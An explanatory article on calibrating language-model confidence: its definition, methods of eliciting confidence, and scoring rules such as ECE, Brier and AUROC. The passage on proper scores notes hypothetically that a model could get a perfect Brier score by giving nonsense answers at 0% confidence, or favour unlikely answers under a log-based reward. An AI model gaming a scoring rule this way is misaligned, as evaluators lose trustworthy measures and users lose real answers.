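# Calibration of language model confidence on checkable questions, and why it is hard to extend to open-ended tasks

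## What does it mean for a language model's confidence to be calibrated?

A language model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. The idea comes from weather forecasting and the psychology of judgement. Confidence here means the probability the model assigns to an answer being right, whether the model states that probability or researchers derive it from the model's internal probabilities or behaviour. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to each of 100 answers. If about 80 of them are right, the model is calibrated at that level. If only 60 are right, it is overconfident there, and if 95 are right, it is underconfident.

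### How a language model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. A typical vocabulary has 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026). Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The capital of Australia is", it might assign most of the probability to "Canberra" and a little to "Sydney". Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete.

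Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's successive tokens gives the probability the model assigns to that exact wording, which need not equal the probability that the answer is true. For example, "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" give the same answer, but the model can assign them different probabilities. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, give this as one reason why confidence is harder to define for free text than for older classifiers, which chose from a fixed list of labels.

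A base model is trained only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. It continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant or a reasoner. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the subject, describes the main methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates good responses to example instructions. Preference tuning, which includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), steers the model towards answers that people prefer, or that a small network trained to predict human preferences scores highly. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses tasks whose outcomes a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer matches. Many current models are also reasoning systems, which, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains, use extra computing power to generate intermediate steps before a final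 answer. None of these methods rewards an honest confidence figure unless developers build that reward in, and base and post-trained models can differ considerably in calibration.

### The definition and where it came from

The formal condition is short:

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

Among all the answers to which the model gives confidence p, the share that is right equals p.

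Weather forecasters were comparing stated confidence with outcomes by 1906, when W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia, proposed attaching a numerical degree of probability to each prediction and reported how 1,951 of these predictions had fared. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of the early research, reports that 98.5% of the predictions Cooke marked "almost certain" came true, as did 93.8% of those marked as of normal probability and 78.7% of those marked "doubtful". The high success rate of the "doubtful" predictions is one reason to express confidence in numbers rather than words. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) later gave the definition that textbooks repeat, under which a forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events given a probability of 30% occur 30% of the time in the long run.

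Psychologists applied the same test to ordinary people, usually by asking a general-knowledge question with two possible answers (is London or New York farther north?) and then asking how likely the chosen answer was to be right. *Probability Judgment Accuracy* (Yates, Zhu and colleagues, 1989) summarises an experiment by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1977) in which participants were 72.4% certain on average but right 63.8% of the time. Psychologists repeatedly found overconfidence of this kind. Weather forecasters did far better. For rain forecasts that the US Weather Bureau collected in 1967 and 1968, Lichtenstein and colleagues report an average error of only three percentage points in the first forecast period. The meteorologist Allan Murphy attributed this partly to years of experience with probabilities.

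### A property of a set of answers

A calibrated model gets about 20 of every 100 answers it gives at 80% confidence wrong, so a single such error is no evidence of bad calibration. Lichtenstein and colleagues note that one false proposition does not discredit a judge who gave it a probability of 0.7, but that something is wrong if the judge gives 0.7 to 10,000 independent propositions and only 25 are true. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) therefore calls calibration a population-level property.

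Small tests can therefore mislead. Lichtenstein and colleagues simulated an assessor who says 20% when the correct probability is 35%, and 80% when it is 70%. Their preliminary results suggested that on a test of 100 items, this assessor could look perfectly calibrated up to half the time.

Calibration also depends on which questions are in the set. Suppose the 100 answers given at 80% consist of 50 about geography, of which 48 are right, and 50 about case law, of which 32 are right. Overall 80 are right, so the calibration is perfect, but a lawyer who asks only about case law gets answers that are right 64% of the time. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, make the general point that calibration is a property of a confidence measure together with a particular collection of questions, and that a measure calibrated on the whole collection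 can be badly off on any part of it. The same is true of human judges. In a 1962 experiment by Stuart Oskamp, described by Lichtenstein and colleagues, three groups with different amounts of training in psychology judged from personality profiles whether hospital patients were psychiatric or medical cases. All the groups were overconfident in general, but on the easy profiles they were underconfident, with 87% of judgements right and an average confidence of 83%. A claim that a model is calibrated is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the questions.

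### Reading a calibration curve

The standard way to show calibration is a calibration curve, also called a reliability diagram. To draw one, an experimenter collects many answers with their confidence figures and groups those with similar confidence (60% to 69%, for example). The experimenter then plots the share of right answers in each group on the vertical axis against the group's average confidence on the horizontal axis. If the model is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal, where accuracy equals confidence.

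A point below the diagonal means overconfidence, since fewer answers are right than the confidence implies, and a point above it means underconfidence. In the study by Yates and colleagues, the answers that Chinese participants gave with 70% confidence were right about 55% of the time, and those they gave with complete certainty were right about 83% of the time, so both points lie well below the diagonal. The number of answers behind each point also matters. These participants gave nearly half of their answers with 100% confidence, so the gap there affected far more answers than the gap at 70%.

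Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, gives an early example from 85 rain forecasts. Rain fell on 7% of occasions when the forecast probability was under 20%, and on half of occasions when it was 80% or more. The forecasts carried information, because rain became more frequent as the stated probability rose. But the stated probabilities did not match how often it rained, and Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust them.

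### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. A model that knows little can have poor accuracy but good calibration if it reports suitably low confidence. The distinction between calibration and discrimination causes more trouble. Discrimination is how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the specific numbers it gives.

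Consider three imaginary models that answer the same 100 questions and get 70 right.

| Confidence given | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| 70% on every answer | Perfect | None |
| 99% on the 70 right answers, 95% on the 30 wrong ones | Very poor: average confidence is about 98% | Perfect |
| 90% on 60 answers, of which 54 are right; 40% on the other 40, of which 16 are right | Perfect | Partial |

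The model that gives 70% every time meets the definition exactly, and its calibration curve is a single point on the diagonal, but it doesn't help anyone find the 30 errors. This example recurs throughout the literature. In Dawid's version, a forecaster announces the long-run frequency of rain every day. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the example to justify reporting a measure of discrimination alongside the calibration error. The model that gives 99% or 95% has the opposite fault. Someone who knew to set a threshold at 97% could find every mistake, but the percentages are close to worthless if taken at face value. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) concludes from similar small examples that neither calibration nor discrimination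 implies the other. It also criticizes earlier work on confidence over the meanings of answers for mostly testing discrimination and neglecting calibration.

In real data too, one group can be less well calibrated than another but better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Yates and colleagues gave the same 29 questions to 62 people in China and 44 in the United States. Overall, the two groups' probability judgements were about equally good. The median Chinese participant was overconfident by 13 percentage points, against 7 for the median American, but the Chinese group made up for this by better separating right answers from wrong ones.

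*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three sources of confidence: the model's own statement, a behavioural signal based on consensus, and a signal from inside the model. The average gaps between confidence and accuracy were 3.6, 4.3 and 3.7 percentage points, too close to rank the signals by calibration error alone. But the behavioural signal had more than twice the resolution of the model's stated confidence. Resolution measures how far a forecaster sorts cases into groups with different success rates. Each signal's pooled calibration figure came from a somewhat different set of questions, so the near-tie in calibration error deserves some caution.

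### What the number is for

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe that two models that are each right 90% of the time are not interchangeable if one flags its errors and the other presents them exactly like its correct answers. Users trust a model more when it sounds sure, so they tend to act on wrong answers that sound certain and double-check right ones that sound hesitant.

Confidence figures need to be accurate, not just correctly ranked, for a user to decide which answers to check. Suppose a company uses a model to read invoices, and checking an answer by hand costs $5 while an undetected error costs $50. Checking saves money on average when the chance of error is above 10%, which for a calibrated model means confidence below 90%. The company can then accept an answer at 95% unchecked, with an expected loss of $2.50. But if answers at 95% are right only 75% of the time, each unchecked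 answer costs $12.50 on average, and the company would do better to check them all. With good discrimination alone, the company could check the riskiest invoices first but would not know when to stop.

Automated systems face the same choice without a person checking the answer. Matta and colleagues list three uses of confidence in such systems: abstaining (declining to answer), passing a hard question to a stronger model, and combining the outputs of several models. An agent, a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, can use confidence to decide whether to act, look something up or ask a person. Hu and colleagues stress that one bad decision here can make all the later steps go wrong. They also distinguish confidence in one specific answer from uncertainty, which is how widely belief is spread over all the possible answers. Confidence in an answer helps a system decide whether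 to accept it, while a wide spread is a reason to abstain or use a tool.

It also matters when the system asks the model for its confidence. Asking before the model starts work would take the least compute. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared confidence before and after solving a problem. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on mathematics, confidence before solving was no better than chance at separating problems the model got right from those it got wrong, scoring 0.50 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Confidence after solving scored 0.79. The gain varied by subject and was modest for factual recall.

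### The two inputs

Measuring calibration requires a confidence figure for each answer and a judgment of whether the answer is right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that most existing benchmarks already provide the judgment, by matching the answer to a reference, running tests on code or checking the final result of a calculation, and that an experimenter can ask for a confidence figure on almost any task. Yet when they looked through the technical reports for recent releases from nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, they found no calibration results. The older GPT-4 report did include calibration results. They present their survey as an illustration and acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases.

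It is easy to judge whether an answer is right only for checkable questions, meaning those where someone can mark answers right or wrong against an agreed key with reasonable effort. Open-ended tasks, such as writing an essay, giving advice or planning research, have many acceptable outputs or no agreed key.

Papers use the term "open-ended" in two ways. Some apply it to any question that comes without a list of options, so the model must write a short answer of its own. Lichtenstein and colleagues had such a category in 1976, with the example "What is absinthe?" Differently worded answers, such as "a liqueur" and "a kind of strong spirit", may both deserve credit, but the question is checkable because there is a fact to mark against. Hu and colleagues' example "What book should I read next?" is open-ended in a stronger sense, because many replies would be good and which ones are good depends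 on the reader. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that tasks of this sort have no single target text whose probability could serve as the confidence figure, and that it is also hard to define what counts as a correct answer.

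## How is a confidence figure obtained from a language model?

Researchers have five main ways of getting a confidence figure, and these can produce very different figures for the same answer. Suppose a model is asked "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" and answers Michio Sugeno, which matches the answer key. The question comes from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that Wei, Nguyen and colleagues introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). The confidence figures in this table, and all later numbers about this question, are invented for illustration.

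| Method | Figure | Access needed | Extra cost | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 34% | Probabilities of the answer's tokens | None | How likely the model was to produce that exact wording |
| Self-evaluation | 75% | Probabilities of "True" and "False" | One short extra run | How likely the model is to label the answer true |
| Stated confidence | 95% | Text only | A few tokens, or hundreds if the model reasons first | The number the model writes on request |
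| Sampled agreement | 70% | Text only | Often 10 to 100 answers, plus the work of grouping them | How stable the answer is over repeated attempts |
| Probe | 62% | The model's internal activations | Labelled questions for training, then very little | Whatever property the labels recorded |

### Token probabilities

Suppose the software splits "Michio Sugeno" into four tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.40, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.98. Their product is about 0.34. In general, an answer y made of T tokens, given in reply to a question x, has the probability

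p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1}).

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that this is the only confidence signal built into a language model. Researchers have to elicit or interpret the others.

Long answers score poorly on this measure, because every extra token multiplies the product by a number below 1. The usual remedy is length normalisation, which takes the T-th root of the product to give a kind of average probability per token. For "Michio Sugeno" that is about 0.76. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) note in *Semantic Uncertainty* that the practice has had some empirical success but little theoretical justification, and that it amounts to assuming that uncertainty does not depend on length. The normalised figure is also no longer a probability, because the figures for mutually exclusive wordings can add up to more than 1. Suppose the model could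 instead have answered just "Sugeno", in two tokens with probabilities of 0.25 and 0.98. The product is about 0.25 and its square root about 0.49, so the normalised figures for the two wordings add up to 1.25.

Length normalisation also doesn't account for "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" being the same answer. The model gives this answer a total probability of about 0.58, but the product of the token probabilities for either wording is only part of that total. Adding up the probabilities of every possible wording would solve the problem, but there are far too many to list. Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem because each answer can be reduced to a single token. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed the model lettered options and compared the probabilities of the letters.

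### Self-evaluation

Kadavath and colleagues also asked the model to judge its own answers. After collecting an answer, they gave the model a new prompt containing the question and that answer, and asked whether the answer was true or false. The confidence figure is the probability that the next token is "True", which they called P(True). The model may spread that probability over "True", "TRUE" and versions with a leading space. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) therefore adds up the probabilities of each word's variants and divides the total for "True" by the total for both words. If the variants of "True" total 0.60 and those of "False" 0.20, the confidence is 0.60 / 0.80, or 75%.

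This figure applies to a claim, whatever its wording, so "Sugeno" and "Michio Sugeno" can both score highly. The weakness is that models tend to rate their own answers as plausible. Kadavath and colleagues got better results when the prompt also listed several other answers the model had given to the same question. In this example, the prompt might list "John Hopfield" and "Sugeno" before asking the model to judge "Michio Sugeno".

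Self-evaluation requires an extra run of the model, while token probabilities are produced along with the answer. Phalod tested whether the extra run is worthwhile, using five open models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and two multiple-choice tests. ARC-Challenge contains hard questions of knowledge and reasoning, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. Phalod scored each option by its token probabilities, with and without length normalisation, and rescaled the scores to sum to 1 across the options. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. This measure of discrimination is called AUROC, and a value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

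| Model | ARC: normalised | ARC: product | ARC: self-evaluation | TruthfulQA: normalised | TruthfulQA: product | TruthfulQA: self-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.693 | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.634 | 0.548 |
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.693 | 0.759 | 0.590 | 0.659 | 0.608 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 | 0.537 | 0.525 | 0.562 | 0.503 | 0.363 |
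| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.463 | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.494 |

On ARC-Challenge, self-evaluation was the best method for telling right answers from wrong ones in three of the five models. The other two got only 28% of the questions right, so their scores are a poor guide to how a competent model would do. On TruthfulQA, the plain product beat self-evaluation for all five, and TinyLlama's wrong answers tended to get higher confidence than its right ones. Phalod suggests that self-evaluation may detect weak reasoning but miss fluent false answers, but stresses that the two tests differ in too many ways to establish this. Changing the prompt's wording to present the task as an audit also raised Qwen-1.5B's score on TruthfulQA from 0.548 to 0.620.

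Self-evaluation and the plain product were sometimes scored on different answers, because self-evaluation judged the answers picked by the normalised scores, while the product picked its own. This may be why the ranking of the two methods can reverse in use. When Qwen-7B kept the 80% of ARC answers with the highest confidence, 27.1% of those it kept were wrong under self-evaluation and 23.5% under the product. In some settings self-evaluation also improved discrimination but made calibration worse.

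### Stated confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model for a figure. The SimpleQA prompt requests the model's best guess and "a confidence score between 0% to 100%", and the model might reply "Michio Sugeno" and 95. Prompts vary a good deal. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) makes the request in a separate message after the answer and forbids any reasoning or explanation. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows the model its earlier answer and has it pick one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each standing for a range of ten percentage points.

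Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite Tian and colleagues (2023) among the evidence that stated confidence is sometimes better calibrated than token probabilities in models trained to follow instructions. But Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that a model could give one answer with 100% confidence and then, when asked the same question again, a different answer with 95%. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, cite this result as a sign that stated confidence is unreliable, since the two probabilities cannot both be correct.

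Newer models still rely on a few confidence values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100 on questions of knowledge, arithmetic and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its replies, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. Gemini stated 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often stated 95, and was right 85% of the time when it did.

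The choice of scale also affected how well the confidence figure separated right answers from wrong ones. Dai and Wang measured this discrimination, adjusted for task difficulty, with 1 as the ideal. Every model did better on a scale of 0 to 20 than on the usual 0 to 100, though GPT-5.2 improved only slightly, from 0.92 to 0.95. On a scale of 60 to 100, GPT-5.2 fell to 0.69 because its replies bunched near the top. On an odd scale of 3 to 38, 21% of one model's replies were well outside the range. A person who understood the instruction would convert one scale into the other, so part of the number seems to reflect a tendency to write certain round figures.

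*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* found an even larger effect when it compared three ways of asking small Qwen2.5 models for their confidence: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing. If the three formats measured one underlying confidence, they would rank the questions in a similar order. The researchers had set a minimum rank correlation of 0.60, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. The correlations were 0.13, 0.25 and −0.07. In the answer-or-pass format, a right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two and a pass scored zero, so answering scores better than passing on average when confidence is above two thirds. Yet the models passed on 27% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of 90 or more. The largest model tested had only 7 billion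 parameters, and larger ones may be more consistent.

### Sampled agreement

A language model usually picks its tokens partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Sampled agreement measures confidence in an answer as the share of attempts that give it, even if the wording differs. Suppose ten attempts at the Rosenblatt question give "Michio Sugeno" four times, "Sugeno" twice, "Professor Michio Sugeno" once, "John Hopfield" twice and "Lotfi Zadeh" once. Seven of the ten answers refer to Sugeno, so the confidence in Sugeno is 70%.

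Grouping the answers is the difficult step. Wei and colleagues asked each SimpleQA question 100 times and grouped the answers by matching their text. Exact matching would give "Michio Sugeno" only 40% in this example. Kuhn and colleagues group answers by meaning, putting two together if each implies the other in the context of the question. They test this with a small language model trained to recognise implication. When they checked 300 generated answers by hand, the model was right about 93% of the time on one set of questions and 96% on another. Comparing answers takes little compute relative to generating them, and they found that fewer than 20 answers per question were often enough.

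Kuhn and colleagues did not use the largest group's share. Their measure, semantic entropy, describes how widely the answers spread over all the groups:

SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c),

where p(c) is the probability of meaning c and the sum runs over all the meanings found. It is zero when every answer means the same thing and rises as they scatter. With shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, it comes to about 0.80 using natural logarithms. Treating every wording as a separate answer would give 1.47 and make the model look much less certain than it is. Entropy can rank questions from safest to riskiest, but it is not the probability that an answer is right, so a test of calibration needs another figure, such as the largest group's share.

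The original version estimates p(c) from token probabilities. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) added a version that only counts answers, so it also works on models that don't provide token probabilities, and it performed about as well. With ten answers per question, semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings. The models were from the generation of LLaMA 2, and P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so the gap may be smaller today. The method can also group answers incorrectly. One model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998", and the method put these in different groups and flagged a correct answer as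 unreliable.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) based a calibration measure on agreement among a model's sampled answers, partly because commercial services often hide token probabilities. Their paper, *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, uses "open-ended" to mean short free-text answers that do have an answer key. They named the measure Sem-ECE, after expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence. For each question, they collected 50 answers, had GPT-5.4 group them by meaning, and marked them against the key.

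The goal is to estimate the true probability of the model's most likely meaning. The obvious estimate, the largest group's share of the attempts, tends to be too high. Suppose a model is equally likely to name Sugeno or Hopfield. In 50 attempts, one name will usually lead by chance. If it leads by 28 to 22, the estimate is 56%, although the true probability is 50%. Wang and colleagues instead pick the leading answer from 25 of the attempts, measure its share among the other 25, and average the results over ten random splits. This held-out estimate tends to be slightly low, because the leading answer in the first half is sometimes not the model's most likely one. The two estimates converge as the number of attempts grows.

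They tested five commercial models on SimpleQA, on PopQA (questions about little-known subjects) and on the expert-level questions of Humanity's Last Exam. The SimpleQA results, with calibration errors in percentage points, were:

| Model | Accuracy | Error: stated confidence | Error: largest share | Error: held-out share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34% | 52 | 20 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48% | 20 | 35 | 35 |
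| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 61% | 38 | 18 | 17 |
| Grok 4.20 | 23% | 61 | 36 | 35 |
| Mistral Large | 26% | 60 | 52 | 51 |

The held-out share had the lowest error of the three in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and test, and stated confidence had the lowest in the other three. Part of this advantage may come from the scoring, since Wang and colleagues counted any reply without a readable percentage as 100% confident. The correction for chance is small compared with the remaining errors, which were still 44 to 67 points on Humanity's Last Exam. According to Wang and colleagues' own analysis, the held-out share also gives a calibration error on some fairly close questions that is lower but further from the true one.

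Most of the remaining error arises because agreement measures whether an answer is stable and does not directly measure whether it is right. If the model had answered "John Hopfield" all ten times, sampled agreement would be 100%, semantic entropy would be zero, and more attempts would not expose the mistake. Claude Opus 4.6 was right on 48% of the SimpleQA questions, but its largest group held 83.5% of the answers on average. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is for confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They say it does not help with errors that a model has learned from its training data and repeats consistently.

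The other drawback of sampling is the computation it requires. Podolak and Verma compared stated confidence with semantic entropy on 270 questions, using a 32-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Sampling ten answers took about 14 times as many tokens as stating one answer and a percentage without reasoning. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.56 for the stated percentage. But when the model reasoned for about 200 tokens before answering, which made the computation similar, the AUROC of stated confidence rose to 0.72 overall. On factual questions it rose to 0.84, compared with 0.89 for semantic entropy. A second model that read only the reasoning predicted errors almost as well as the first model's own percentage did after a long chain of thought. Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no hidden confidence it can report, and that the percentage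 sums up the alternatives it has written out. The result shows that the written reasoning contains most of the useful information, but a test of one model on 270 questions cannot rule out a usable signal inside the model.

### Probes

A probe uses a model's activations to estimate how likely the model is to answer a question correctly. Activations are the numbers that each layer of the model computes for every token. To build a probe, researchers run the model on many questions with known answers, record the activations at the last token of each question, and label each question by whether the model then answered it correctly. They then fit a simple classifier, usually logistic regression, which learns a weight for each activation. For the Rosenblatt question, the weighted sum of the activations might convert to a 62% probability of a correct answer, before the model has written any of its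 answer.

Kadavath and colleagues trained a similar predictor, an extra output on the model that estimates P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. They found that it was often poorly calibrated on kinds of task it had not been trained on. Farquhar and colleagues trained a classifier on a model's activations, and it did worse when the training and test questions came from different sets. A probe therefore requires labelled questions that resemble the ones users will ask. It also requires access to the model's internals, which in practice means open weights or the developer's cooperation.

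What a probe measures depends on the labels used to train it. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, the label was whether ten sampled answers disagreed more than usual, so the probe predicted consistency rather than correctness. On factual questions, it could do this from the early layers onwards. But in 9 of 11 combinations of model and factual test, a classifier given only the words in the question did at least as well as the probe at the layer where the probe's signal first appeared. For the 7-billion-parameter assistant model on SimpleQA, the probe scored 0.73 at that layer and 0.85 at its best layer, while the word-based classifier scored 0.80. Much of the early signal may therefore reflect which kinds of question tend to be hard, with only a modest addition from the model's own knowledge.

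### Why a result for one method does not carry over to another

Each method measures a different thing, so good calibration on one implies little about the others. Suppose a model has learned from a faulty web page that Hopfield won in 2010. Its token probabilities and sampled agreement will both be high, because it gives that name every time. P(True) might be lower if the model rates the answer as doubtful when asked to check it, and the stated figure might be 95 because the model writes 95 for most things. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated when its stated confidence is not, or the reverse, and they ask that every evaluation specify which signal it tested. Users normally see only the text, so well-calibrated token probabilities don't make the percentage they read trustworthy.

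In the Qwen2.5 comparison, the raw stated figures and the probe's figures were also only weakly related, with a rank correlation of 0.09. When the researchers rescaled each of the three signals to fit the observed accuracy and compared them on the same 842 questions, the calibration errors were no longer nearly tied. Stated confidence had the smallest error, 3.7 percentage points against 7.0 for sampled agreement, but mostly because it stayed close to the average accuracy on every question. Sampled agreement had the lowest mean squared gap between confidence and outcome, a score that also depends on how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

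Different methods may give confidence figures for different answers. Sampled agreement applies to the most common of many answers, while stated confidence applies to the single answer it came with. In Podolak and Verma's experiment, the most common of ten quick answers was right 37% of the time, while the single answer given after 200 tokens of reasoning was right 55% of the time. A difference in calibration between two methods can therefore come from the answers as much as from the confidence figures.

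## How is calibration scored when the right answers are known?

Once each answer has a confidence figure and has been marked right or wrong, an experimenter can summarise the whole set in a single score. Researchers use several such scores, which can rank the same two models in opposite orders. Marking mistakes affect all of these scores, because they are calculated as if every answer had been marked correctly.

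Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 90% confidence to 50 of its answers, of which 35 are right, and 60% to the other 50, of which 30 are right. In the formulas below, N is the number of answers, pᵢ is the confidence in answer i, written as a fraction, and yᵢ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

### Five scores for one set of answers

The simplest score is average confidence minus accuracy:

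overconfidence = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ).

Average confidence in the example is 75% and accuracy is 65%, so the score is 0.10. A negative score means underconfidence. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports this score for 15 commercial models and calls it the "calibration gap". The score's weakness is that opposite errors cancel. If 40 of the answers at 60% had been right instead of 30, the model would be 20 points underconfident in that group and 20 points overconfident in the other, and the score would be zero.

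Expected calibration error (ECE) ignores the direction of each gap. For answers grouped by confidence into bins, it is

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b, acc(b) is the share of them that are right and conf(b) is their average confidence. The answers at 90% have a gap of 0.20 and those at 60% have none. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

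The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

At 90% confidence, a right answer adds 0.01 to the sum of squared errors and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 60%, the figures are 0.16 and 0.36. The total is 35 × 0.01 + 15 × 0.81 + 30 × 0.16 + 20 × 0.36 = 24.5, and dividing by the 100 answers gives a Brier score of 0.245. Lower is better, and zero is perfect. Brier's original 1950 formula gives twice this number because it adds up the squared errors for both possible outcomes.

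The logarithmic score uses a logarithm in place of the square:

log score = −(1/N) Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)].

Lower is again better, and the example comes to about 0.719. The two scores differ most on confident mistakes. A wrong answer at 99% adds 0.98 to the Brier sum and 4.6 to the logarithmic one. At 100% it adds 1 to the Brier sum, but the logarithmic penalty is infinite, so one such mistake makes the average for the entire test infinite. This is a practical problem for stated confidence because some models write "100" on most questions. An experimenter using the logarithmic score has to cap confidence below 100%, and the choice of cap affects the result.

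AUROC measures discrimination. It compares every right answer with every wrong one and counts a tie as half:

AUROC = (pairs where the right answer has higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs.

The example has 65 × 35 = 2,275 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 35 × 20 = 700 of them, and 1,125 are ties, which count as half. AUROC is therefore (700 + 562.5) / 2,275, or about 0.555, barely better than the 0.5 expected from chance.

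The next table compares this model with two others that give the same answers. One assigns 65% confidence to every answer. The other is a corrected version of the original model that assigns 70% where the original assigned 90%.

| Score | 90% or 60% | 65% every time | 70% or 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| ECE | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.245 | 0.2275 | 0.225 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.719 | 0.647 | 0.642 |
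| AUROC | 0.555 | 0.5 | 0.555 |

The model that always reports 65% confidence does better than the original on every score except AUROC, even though its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It has the same ECE as the corrected model. The corrected model has better Brier and logarithmic scores, but the difference is small because its two groups differ in accuracy by only ten points.

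### What a proper score guarantees

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability. The proof for the Brier score takes two lines. Let q be the true probability that an answer is right, and p the confidence that the model reports. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term does not depend on p, and the first is zero only when p = q, so reporting any other value of p makes the expected score worse.

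The Brier score is proper, meaning that a model gets its best expected score by reporting its actual chance of being right. This depends on squaring the distance between confidence and outcome. If the distance were not squared, a model with a 70% chance of being right would expect a score of 0.42 if it reported 70% and 0.30 if it reported 100%. Lower scores are better, so it would do best by exaggerating its confidence. The logarithmic score is also proper.

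This guarantee covers the stated confidence but not the choice of answer. If an answer has probability q of being right and the model reports q honestly, the expected Brier score is q(1 − q), which is zero when q is zero. A model could therefore answer every question with obvious nonsense, state 0% confidence and get a perfect Brier score. One fix is to add a point for each right answer, and *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) compares two ways of doing this. One point for a right answer, minus the Brier penalty, gives an honest model an expected total of q², so a likelier answer always scores better. With the logarithmic penalty, the expected total falls as q rises from zero to about 27%, then rises. An answer with a 1% chance of being right would score about −0.05 on average and one with a 25% chance would score −0.31, so a model tuned to that total would do better to give the less likely answer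 and report 1% confidence in it.

### Splitting the Brier score

Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score is the sum of three parts. When all the answers in a bin have the same confidence,

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average squared gap between each bin's confidence and its accuracy. Lower is better, despite the name. In the example, reliability is 0.5 × (0.90 − 0.70)² + 0.5 × 0 = 0.02. Resolution is the average squared difference between each bin's accuracy and overall accuracy, which here is 0.5 × (0.70 − 0.65)² + 0.5 × (0.60 − 0.65)² = 0.0025. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy and is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. Reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty is 0.02 − 0.0025 + 0.2275 = 0.245.

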